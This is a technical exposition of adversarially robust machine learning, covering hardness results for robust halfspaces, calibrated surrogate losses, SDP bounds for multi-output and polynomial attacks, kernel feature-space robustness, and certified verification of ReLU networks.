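Under ℓ2 attacks, the search can ignore most directions in the input space. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three authors, used this. If the best weights w have length 1 and give most examples a margin of at least γ, the average of (w·x)² is at least about γ². This average is wᵀSw, where S is the average of xxᵀ. Because no input is longer than 1, the eigenvalues of S add up to at most 1, so fewer than 2/γ² of them can exceed γ²/2. The best weights must have a large component in the directions of these eigenvalues.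 For γ = 0.1 there are fewer than 200 such directions, even with a million features. The algorithm guesses this component, looks at the examples it still gets wrong, and repeats.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the best weights may be spread over about 1/γ² of the d features, and the algorithm must find those features. Trying every combination takes about d^(1/γ²) steps. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no proper algorithm can do much better, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerns 3SAT, the problem of satisfying many logical clauses of up to three terms each. Roughly, the conjecture is that it takes exponential time to distinguish satisfiable instances from those where every assignment violates a fixed share of the clauses.

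The proof encodes a puzzle in which each of k items is given one of many colours, and the colours within certain groups of Δ items must match according to given rules. Each feature stands for a pair of one item and one colour, and the intended predictor puts weight 1/k on each of the k chosen pairs. The main test examples give the features random signs, with the same sign for features whose colours match within a group. If all the colours match, the score is a sum of k/Δ random terms of size Δ/k and is typically of size √(Δ/k), whereas if none match, it is a sum of k terms of size 1/k and is typically of size 1/√k. A good colouring therefore allows a larger margin γ, of order 1/√k. Since k is then of order 1/γ², a much faster learner would solve the puzzle much faster than trying all the colourings.

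This lower bound covers only small values of ν, so a faster algorithm may exist for a defender who is content to withstand attacks a tenth as large. It also can't rule out algorithms with approximation factors of 2 or more, because even the intended weights fail on at least about half of the random-sign examples.

For ℓ2 attacks, the 2019 paper gives a nearly matching lower bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which makes the same kind of claim about solving 3SAT exactly. The bound applies even if the halfspace need only be accurate on unaltered inputs. The paper also shows that requiring exactly the lowest error (δ = 0) probably makes the problem harder still. An algorithm for this version with running time polynomial in d, apart from a factor depending on γ, would find cliques (groups of mutually connected points in a network) faster than most complexity theorists think possible.

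Weaker guarantees take less computation. The Perceptron runs in polynomial time, but its error on unaltered inputs can be up to 1/γ times the lowest robust error. If γ = 0.1 and the lowest robust error is 2%, the guarantee is only that this error is at most 20%. Predictors that aren't halfspaces can bring the error on unaltered inputs, though not the robust error, down to nearly the lowest robust error in time of about 2^(1/γ) instead of 2^(1/γ²), but the known methods also need a number of examples exponential in 1/γ.

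All these lower bounds concern the hardest datasets, which the proofs construct on purpose. They don't rule out fast, near-optimal training on ordinary data.

### Random label noise is easier

Suppose some halfspace gives every input a normalised margin above γ, but each training label is then flipped with probability η < 1/2. No halfspace fits all the data, and the original halfspace has a robust error of η. Montasser and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a halfspace with a robust error of at most η + t at radius γ/2, for any t > 0. The guarantee extends to a radius of cγ for any fixed 0 < c < 1 and holds for every ℓp norm.

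The algorithm minimises a convex loss over weights with ‖w‖* at most 1. For a margin m, the loss is

- (1 − λ)(1 − m/γ) if m is at most γ
- λ(1 − m/γ) if m is above γ.

With λ = 0, this is the hinge loss rescaled to reach zero at γ. The hinge loss works badly here because a flipped label on an example far from the boundary causes a large loss, while a correct label there gives zero loss however far away the example is. With a positive λ, the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows past γ. The table gives the expected loss over label flips at η = 20%, with margins measured using the true label.

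| Margin divided by γ | Hinge loss | Tilted loss, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.32 |

The hinge loss is higher for a halfspace that classifies everything correctly by a wide margin than for one that leaves examples near the boundary. Under the tilted loss, the extra reward and the extra loss cancel for margins beyond γ, so the true halfspace has an expected loss of 0.32, the lowest possible. Every example with a margin below γ/2 has an expected loss at least 0.24 higher, so weights that nearly minimise the average loss can leave only a few examples below that margin.

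The proof sets λ just above the noise rate η, so the user needs a good estimate of η. Montasser and colleagues minimise the loss with stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent adapted to the norm. If the constants are 1, this takes about 740,000 steps for 784 features, ℓ∞ attacks, γ = 0.1, η = 20% and t = 5%, and each step uses one new example.

The cancellation relies on labels being flipped at random. In the example at the start of this section, the outlier at x = 20 always has the wrong label. If the flips were random, most examples at x = 20 would have the right label and would outweigh the few wrong ones.

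### Calibration

Even with unlimited data and a perfect solver, the weights that minimise a surrogate loss may not minimise the robust error. Theorists often begin with one input at a time. Let π be the probability that an input x has the label +1. If the score is s and the loss is h, the expected loss at x is

πh(s) + (1 − π)h(−s).

A loss is *calibrated* for the robust error if, for every x and every π, bringing its expected value at x close to the minimum also brings the expected robust error at x close to its minimum. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama proved in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) that no convex loss of the margin is calibrated for linear classifiers under ℓ2 attacks. They use no offset and fix the length of the weights at 1, so the score is also the normalised margin.

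The proof uses inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely. At π = ½, a classifier whose score is above γ or below −γ is wrong half the time, whatever the attacker does. If the score lies between −γ and γ, the attacker can make the classifier wrong every time. The score should therefore lie outside this range. But if h is convex, h(s) + h(−s) is convex and symmetric around zero, so it has a minimum at s = 0, where the robust error is 100%.

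The table shows the expected losses at π = ½ and γ = 0.1. The shifted ramp loss in the last column is 1 for negative margins and 1 − m/2 for margins m between 0 and 1.

| Score | Robust error | Hinge | Logistic | Shifted ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The hinge loss is the same at each of these scores, and the logistic loss is lowest at the worst one. The theorem also applies to adversarial training, because with weights of length 1 the robust loss is h(m − γ), which is another convex function of the margin.

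### Non-convex losses and low noise

The shifted ramp loss is calibrated because it isn't convex. It stops rising for wrong predictions, so committing to one side lowers the expected loss. Bao and colleagues show that a bounded, continuous, non-increasing loss is calibrated, under a further condition on its shape, exactly when

h(γ) + h(−γ) > h(s) + h(−s) for every s between γ and 1.

The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^m) meets this condition if shifted to the right by any positive amount. The unshifted loss fails because h(s) + h(−s) always equals 1. The unshifted sigmoid and ramp losses are standard choices against label noise, so protection against wrong labels doesn't imply protection against altered inputs.

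In a two-dimensional illustration with an attack budget of 0.1, the best classifier under a shifted ramp loss left 1.2% of the points close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across, compared with 10.4% under a shifted hinge loss. The hinge classifier made fewer errors on unaltered data. The ramp loss is also not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum, and the defender loses convex training's guarantee of a global minimum.

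Convex losses can also be calibrated if π is never too close to 50%. Bao and colleagues assume that |2π − 1| is at least some fixed positive number for every input. This helps with the logistic loss, for example, because the expected loss is lowest at a score of ln(π/(1 − π)), which exceeds 0.1 once π is above about 52.5%. For γ = 0.1, only inputs with π between about 47.5% and 52.5% are a problem. The assumption is plausible for clear images of digits, but less so for predicting which patients will fall ill.

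### From one input to the whole dataset

A loss is *consistent* if minimising its average over the whole distribution also minimises the overall robust error. Bao and colleagues claimed that calibration guarantees consistency, then withdrew the claim after a counterexample by Awasthi, Frank and colleagues in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). Calibration is defined for each input separately, but a linear classifier has to use the same weights for all inputs.

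Suppose, for example, that 60% of inputs are x = 0.15 and 40% are x = −1, all with label +1. Let γ be 0.1, and let the weight be either 1 or −1.

| Weight | Robust error | Average shifted ramp loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.955 |
| −1 | 60% | 0.80 |

Minimising the calibrated ramp loss leads to the worse classifier because the loss is lower at a score of 1 than at 0.15, although both scores withstand the attack. A steeper ramp would lead to the better classifier on this dataset, but not on one where the two groups are nearly equal in size and the first lies just beyond 0.1. No continuous loss can reproduce the robust error's jump at γ. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no continuous surrogate loss is consistent for the robust error.

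Consistency can be restored under certain conditions, the main one being that some classifier in the class attains the minimum of the surrogate loss. One loss that works for linear classifiers is a ramp that falls in a straight line from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin ρ. In simulations, many calibrated losses failed when such conditions didn't hold.

Calibration isn't necessary for good results on a particular distribution either. With the equal-variance Gaussian classes described earlier, inputs halfway between the classes have π = ½, yet adversarial training with the hinge or logistic loss still minimises the robust error.

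## Several outputs, nonlinear features and neural networks

The exact methods for halfspaces and linear regression work because a perturbation δ affects the loss only through the number w·δ. A predictor with several outputs, nonlinear features or hidden layers lacks this property, so the attacker has to balance several effects. Whether a computer can find the best balance depends on the perturbation set.

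### Predicting several numbers at once

Suppose a linear regression predicts k targets. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per target and one column per feature, and its residuals form a vector r = Wx + b − y. An attack δ changes the residuals to r + Wδ, so the attacker maximises ‖r + Wδ‖₂². This is a convex function of δ, so if the perturbation set has corners, at least one of them is a worst case.

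- **ℓ1 attacks.** The ball has 2d corners, each of which puts the whole budget into one feature. The attacker tries all of them.
- **ℓ2 attacks.** The ball has no corners, but the problem is a *trust-region problem*, which means optimising a quadratic function over a ball. It has an exact solution even though it isn't convex.
- **ℓ∞ attacks.** The ball has 2ᵈ corners, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case.

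The ℓ2 solution comes from a bound. Since ‖δ‖₂ is at most ε, adding λ(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²) to the loss can't lower it when λ ≥ 0. If λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, the sum is concave in δ and has a simple maximum. Let σⱼ be the singular values of W (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions), and let cⱼ be the component of r in the j-th of these directions. The worst-case loss is then at most

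λε² + λ Σⱼ cⱼ²/(λ − σⱼ²).

The smallest such bound equals the worst-case loss, so the attacker only has to search over one number. Maurya and colleagues found the same division for graphical models, which describe how variables depend on each other. A Euclidean budget led to a one-dimensional search, and an ℓ∞ budget led to an SDP.

For example, let ε = 1 and let W have the columns (1, 0), (½, √3/2) and (−½, √3/2). The table gives the worst-case squared loss for two starting residuals. The last column gives the easy bound Σⱼ (|rⱼ| + ε‖wⱼ‖₁)², where wⱼ is row j of W. This bound assumes that the attacker can choose a different ℓ∞ perturbation for each output.

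| Residuals before the attack | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, separate attack on each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 4.95 | 9 | 12 |

The separate attacks overestimate the loss because no single perturbation maximises the loss on both outputs. With k outputs, the bound can be up to k times too high.

Repeating the sign method doesn't always find the worst corner either. With residuals (1, 0), the perturbation (1, 1, 1) gives a loss of 7. The gradient there is positive for all three features, so the method returns the same perturbation and never finds (1, 1, −1), which gives a loss of 9. This iteration is a form of the power method that Boyd proposed for matrix norms in 1974. According to *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023), the power method has no rigorous guarantee for arbitrary matrices.

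When r is zero, the worst ℓ∞ loss is ε² times the square of the ∞-to-2 norm of W. This norm is the greatest length of Wδ when no entry of δ exceeds 1 in absolute value. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009) proves that computing it is NP-hard by choosing the matrix so that the best sign vector solves another hard problem.

The problem is hard only when there are many outputs. With two outputs, the possible values of Wδ form a polygon with at most 2d corners, which a computer can list quickly. For 784 features, that is at most 1,568 corners, but with ten outputs the limit is about 6 × 10²⁰.

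If the loss is the largest absolute error among the outputs, the attacker can find the worst perturbation for each output separately and use the most harmful one. The robust loss is then the largest value of |rⱼ| + ε‖wⱼ‖*, for any norm and any number of outputs.

### A semidefinite bound

An SDP gives a much better bound on the squared loss than separate attacks do. Let M be the matrix whose first column is r and whose other columns are those of εW. The worst ℓ∞ loss is the maximum of ‖Ms‖₂² over vectors s of d + 1 signs. (The extra sign on r makes no difference, because flipping every sign leaves the length unchanged.)

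Write A = MᵀM and X = ssᵀ. The loss is then Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, which is linear in X. The matrix X has ones on its diagonal, no negative eigenvalues and rank 1. Only the rank condition is hard to handle, so the relaxation drops it:

maximise Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼXᵢⱼ over symmetric X with Xᵢᵢ = 1 for every i and no negative eigenvalues.

This gives the attacker more options, so the SDP can only overestimate the loss. To bound the overestimate, we write the best X as Xᵢⱼ = uᵢ·uⱼ for unit vectors uᵢ, draw a random Gaussian vector ζ, and use the attack s whose entry sᵢ is the sign of uᵢ·ζ. The average of sᵢsⱼ is (2/π) arcsin(Xᵢⱼ). Neither A nor the matrix with entries arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) − Xᵢⱼ has negative eigenvalues, so the average loss of these attacks is at least 2/π times the SDP value. The true worst case therefore lies between about 64% and 100% of the SDP value.

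The factor 2/π applies to the squared norm, and so to the squared loss. The norm itself is overestimated by a factor of at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. *Two Proposals for Robust PCA using Semidefinite Programming* (2010) uses this bound for the 2-to-1 norm, which equals the ∞-to-2 norm of the transposed matrix.

In the example, the SDP gives 4.5 for zero residuals, where the true value is 4, and exactly 9 for residuals (1, 0). *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) extends the pattern of evenly spaced columns and shows that the overestimate reaches at least 23% as the number of columns grows. For other matrices, the overestimate comes arbitrarily close to the limit, a factor of π/2, so a better analysis of this SDP can't improve the constant. A different polynomial-time algorithm probably can't improve it either, because, as *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization*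 (2011) reports, this would contradict the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproven claim about how hard it is to satisfy most of a set of constraints on pairs of variables.

The defender can also train with this bound. The dual of the SDP minimises a sum of variables λ₀ + … + λ_d, so it can become part of a larger minimisation:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ (λᵢ₀ + … + λᵢ_d)

over W, b and λ, subject to the condition that, for every example i, the block matrix

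[ diag(λᵢ)  Mᵢᵀ ; Mᵢ  I ]

has no negative eigenvalues.

Mᵢ depends linearly on W and b, so this is an SDP. The weights it finds have a robust training loss at most π/2 times the lowest possible. But the program needs a matrix of size d + k + 1 for each example, so it is practical only for small problems.

### The multi-class logistic loss

Unlike the distance to the decision boundary, the multi-class logistic loss depends on all the rival classes together, so the attacker may have to compromise between them. If the correct class c leads rival k by a gap of g_k, the loss after an attack is

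log(1 + Σₖ exp(−g_k + (w_k − w_c)·δ)).

In the earlier example, class A has weights (3, −2, 1) and leads B by 3 and C by 1.8. The table shows the loss for an ℓ2 budget of 0.4.

| Perturbation | Logistic loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.195 |
| Straight towards C | 0.427 |
| Straight towards B | 0.429 |
| Best compromise | 0.444 |
| A different perturbation for each rival (upper bound) | 0.464 |

For ℓ1 attacks, the attacker can again try all 2d corners. For ℓ∞ attacks, the problem is NP-hard because computing the matrix norm reduces to it. To see this, suppose the correct class has zero weights, each row v of a matrix gives two rival classes with weights tv and −tv, and all offsets are zero. The loss is then log(1 + 2Σ cosh(t v·δ)), where the sum is over the rows v. Since cosh(z) is close to 1 + z²/2 for small z, the worst δ for small enough t maximises Σ(v·δ)².

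The upper bound in the last row of the table has a closed form,

log(1 + Σₖ exp(−g_k + ε‖w_k − w_c‖*)).

This upper bound is convex in the weights, and with K classes it exceeds the true worst case by at most log(K − 1), or about 2.2 for ten classes. A defender who wants an exact method can use a multi-class hinge loss, which penalises only the highest-scoring rival class. Its robust version is the larger of 0 and the maximum of 1 − g_k + ε‖w_k − w_c‖* over all rivals k, and minimising it is a convex program.

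### Polynomial features

A linear model can fit curved patterns if it uses nonlinear features, such as squares and products of the inputs. Its score is then w·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the vector of features. This is still linear in w, so ordinary training is as easy as before. But the attacker changes x rather than φ(x), and so cannot change the features independently. For example, if the features are x and x², an attacker who can move x within an interval can reach only an arc of a parabola. If the features are all pairwise products of d inputs, a box of inputs becomes a curved set in a space of about d²/2 dimensions.

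The robust hinge loss is still convex in w, but evaluating it can be hard. Gradient-based attacks can also miss adversarial perturbations. For example, if the score is 1 + 4x₁x₂, its gradient at the input (0, 0) is zero, so the fast gradient sign method finds no attack. Yet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, moving the input to (0.6, −0.6) lowers the score to −0.44.

*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) studies ℓ∞ attacks on classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial. For degree 2, the attacker must maximise a quadratic function whose matrix may have negative eigenvalues, so the 2/π guarantee doesn't apply. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, the SDP can then overestimate the maximum by a factor of order ln d.

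Awasthi and colleagues therefore keep the target value fixed and let the perturbation exceed its budget. They replace each change zᵢ with a vector uᵢ of length at most ε and use a unit vector u₀ to represent the number 1. Their SDP is

maximise Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢ uᵢ·u₀ + c,

where zᵀAz + b·z + c is the amount by which the perturbed score favours the wrong class. If the optimal value is negative, no attack of size ε succeeds. Otherwise, the method sets zᵢ to uᵢ·u₀ plus Gaussian noise, correlated so that the average of each product zᵢzⱼ equals uᵢ·uⱼ. On average, this random perturbation attains the SDP value, so after a few draws one very likely does at least as well as the best attack of size ε.

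The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most ε, so the largest change across d features is of order ε√(ln d). With 784 features, it is typically at most about 3.3ε. The method therefore either proves that no attack of size ε exists or finds one that may be several times larger. An input vulnerable only to attacks between those sizes can fall into either case.

The same loss of precision also occurs in training. If some degree-2 classifier has zero robust error at budget ε, the method of Awasthi and colleagues finds one with low robust error at a budget smaller by a factor of order √(ln d). For halfspaces, the same method achieves low robust error at the full budget ε.

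They also proved that some loss is unavoidable, assuming that some problem in NP has no fast randomised algorithm. Even if a degree-2 classifier with zero robust error exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one with robust error below 25% at the same budget. The difficulty comes entirely from the attacker. The labels contain no noise, so without an attacker, a linear program over the coefficients would find a degree-2 classifier that fits the data.

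Proving that one *given* polynomial is hard to check would leave the learner free to pick another that is easy to check. Awasthi and colleagues therefore construct on the order of d² labelled points that force any correct degree-2 classifier to be close to xᵀAx − z, where z is an extra input. Whether such a classifier withstands attacks near x = 0 depends on the maximum of xᵀAx over a small cube, which is known to be hard to compute. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, the same argument shows that training remains intractable even if the budget is reduced by a factor of a small power of ln d.

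### Perturbing features instead of inputs

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, published in October 2025, avoids the curved set by letting the attacker change φ(x) directly. It uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) without computing either vector, so φ(x) can have infinitely many features. The predictor f is linear in these features, and its norm ‖f‖ replaces ‖w‖₂.

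If the attacker can add any vector of length at most ε to φ(x), the robust squared loss is

(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)².

This is the formula for linear regression under ℓ2 attacks, and the reweighting solver also works here, with a kernel ridge regression in each round. Each regression takes about n³ operations, regardless of the number of features. The paper reports that a few rounds are usually enough.

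A budget for features protects a certain range of inputs. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), the squared distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) is 2 − 2k(x, x′). Every change to the input of ℓ2 length at most

√((1/γ) ln(2/(2 − ε²)))

therefore changes the features by at most ε. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this length is 0.071. (The paper's table has ε in place of ε² here, which would give 0.23 and overstate the protection.) For input changes up to this length, the feature-space loss is an upper bound on the true robust loss.

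The bound can be very loose because most vectors near φ(x) aren't the features of any input. Suppose x is a single number and f(x) = exp(−x²), which has ‖f‖ = 1. The feature-space attacker can change the prediction by 0.1 at any x. An attacker who moves x itself by 0.071 can change it by about 0.06 where the curve is steepest and by 0.005 at the peak. So a successful feature-space attack doesn't prove that a harmful input exists. The guarantee also covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to radius 0.071/√d.

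As in the linear case, the user can set the budget without knowing how noisy the targets are. Let σ be the size of the noise and R the size of the true function. With a budget proportional to 1/√n and a kernel such as the Gaussian, the in-sample error is at most of order σR/√n for large n. Kernel ridge regression can match this bound only if its penalty depends on σ/R. Otherwise its bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times as large as σR/√n when σ is ten times R.

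The paper compares this default with kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation and with a predictor trained on approximate attacks on the inputs. The table gives R² on test data.

| Dataset | Feature attacks, clean | Ridge, clean | Feature attacks, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Ridge, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Input attacks, ℓ∞ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
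| US crime | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Wine | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Abalone | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −0.16 | −0.11 |

Surprisingly, training on input attacks does hardly better than ridge regression against those attacks. The paper suggests that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The input-attack baseline may also be weak, since it ran for a fixed 300 passes and, according to the text, trained on attacks of size 0.05, half the size used in the test. The scores under attack are probably optimistic for every method, because nobody can compute the exact worst input for a general kernel predictor.

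A larger feature budget gives more protection but lowers accuracy on clean data. On abalone, a budget of 0.1 raised the attacked score to 0.30 and lowered the clean score to 0.38. The default budget also adapts less well to rough functions than to smooth ones. With one common kernel, the error on a smooth target fell roughly as 1/n, the same rate as for tuned ridge regression. On a target with jumps, it fell as n^(−0.37), compared with n^(−0.63) for tuned ridge regression.

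### Neural networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). If we fix which units are active (z above zero), the network is linear and we can find the worst attack by solving a linear program. But the attacker can switch units on and off, and if m units could be either active or inactive, there are up to 2ᵐ combinations.

Verifying a network means deciding whether any allowed perturbation changes its prediction. This is NP-hard for ℓ∞ attacks, even with one hidden layer. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), so a network with 2k hidden units can compute c − Σⱼ|wⱼ·x|. Its prediction at x = 0 is safe exactly when εM < c, where M is the maximum of Σⱼ|wⱼ·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 1. M is the ∞-to-1 norm of the matrix with rows wⱼ, which is NP-hard to compute. *Estimating the matrix p → q norm*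 credits Rohn with the proof.

Maurya and colleagues write the attack on a network with one hidden layer as minimising a difference of two convex functions, and claim that a standard algorithm for such problems finds the global optimum. In general, that algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point that it cannot improve on, which may not be the optimum. No fast method can always find the optimum unless P equals NP.

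A relaxation makes the problem convex again. Suppose a unit's input z must lie between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The relaxation replaces the rule that the output a equals max(0, z) with three linear conditions:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These conditions describe a triangle that contains the true outputs. Minimising the score under them is an LP, and if the minimum is positive, no allowed perturbation can make the score negative.

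For example, take a network with one input x, hidden outputs a₁ = max(0, x) and a₂ = max(0, x − 0.2), and score 0.3 + a₁ − a₂. If the original input is 0 and ε = 1, the input to the second unit lies between −1.2 and 0.8, so the upper condition is a₂ ≤ 0.4(x + 1). At x = 0 the true value of a₂ is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 0.4.

| Method | Lowest score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.3 |
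| Linear relaxation | −0.1 |
| Separate perturbation for each path | −0.5 |

The network is safe, but the relaxation can't prove it. The last row uses a bound from Khim and Loh, who give the attacker a separate perturbation for each path from the input to the output. Here the attacker lowers x for the first unit and raises it for the second.

The relaxation succeeds with ε = 0.5, where the triangles are smaller and the lowest relaxed score is 0.15. It also succeeds at ε = 1 if we split the problem into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, since it then gives the exact minimum of 0.3 in both halves. Repeated splitting always gives an exact answer eventually, but each split can double the number of cases.

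In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) made the relaxation fast enough for training. Solving an LP for every image and every rival class takes too long, but any feasible solution of the dual LP gives a valid bound. They found a good feasible solution with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. The bound contains a term −ε‖ν‖₁, where ν is the result of that pass and replaces the weights in the linear formula.

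Minimising the worst-case loss under this bound produced a network for handwritten digits with a guaranteed robust error below 5.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. An SDP method from the same period guaranteed a robust error of at most 35%, but it applied only to networks with one hidden layer. On the smaller networks that both methods could handle, Wong and Kolter's method gave lower robust error but higher ordinary error. Exact solvers at the time couldn't handle even medium-sized networks. Later verifiers have handled larger networks.

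Training a neural network on the relaxed bound is not a convex program, unlike training a linear predictor. The relaxation makes the attacker's problem convex for fixed weights, but training also varies the weights, and those of different layers multiply each other. The defender gets a proven bound on the robust error but no guarantee that the weights are the best possible.

Relaxations can also produce attacks. Awasthi and colleagues adapted their SDP to networks with one hidden layer and tested it on a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units, trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3. They compared it with projected gradient descent, the usual iterative gradient attack. The SDP attack succeeded on 297 of 300 images where the gradient attack had succeeded, and on 244 of 800 where the gradient attack had failed. Evaluating the network with the gradient attack alone would therefore have considerably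 overstated its robustness. Each SDP took about 200 seconds to solve, and the method is not guaranteed in general to find an attack on a network when one exists.

### Linear classifiers on internal activations

A linear classifier can also take a language model's internal activations as input, for example to detect whether a text is about a particular subject. The certified radius |w·x + b|/‖w‖* is exact for changes to the activation vector x. It doesn't apply to changes to the text, because replacing one word may move the activations further than the radius, and many activation vectors within the radius may not correspond to any text. A guarantee for the text would need a bound on how far the allowed edits can move the activations, and finding that bound is again a network verification problem. If the list of allowed edits is short, the defender can run each edited text through the model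 and check the result.
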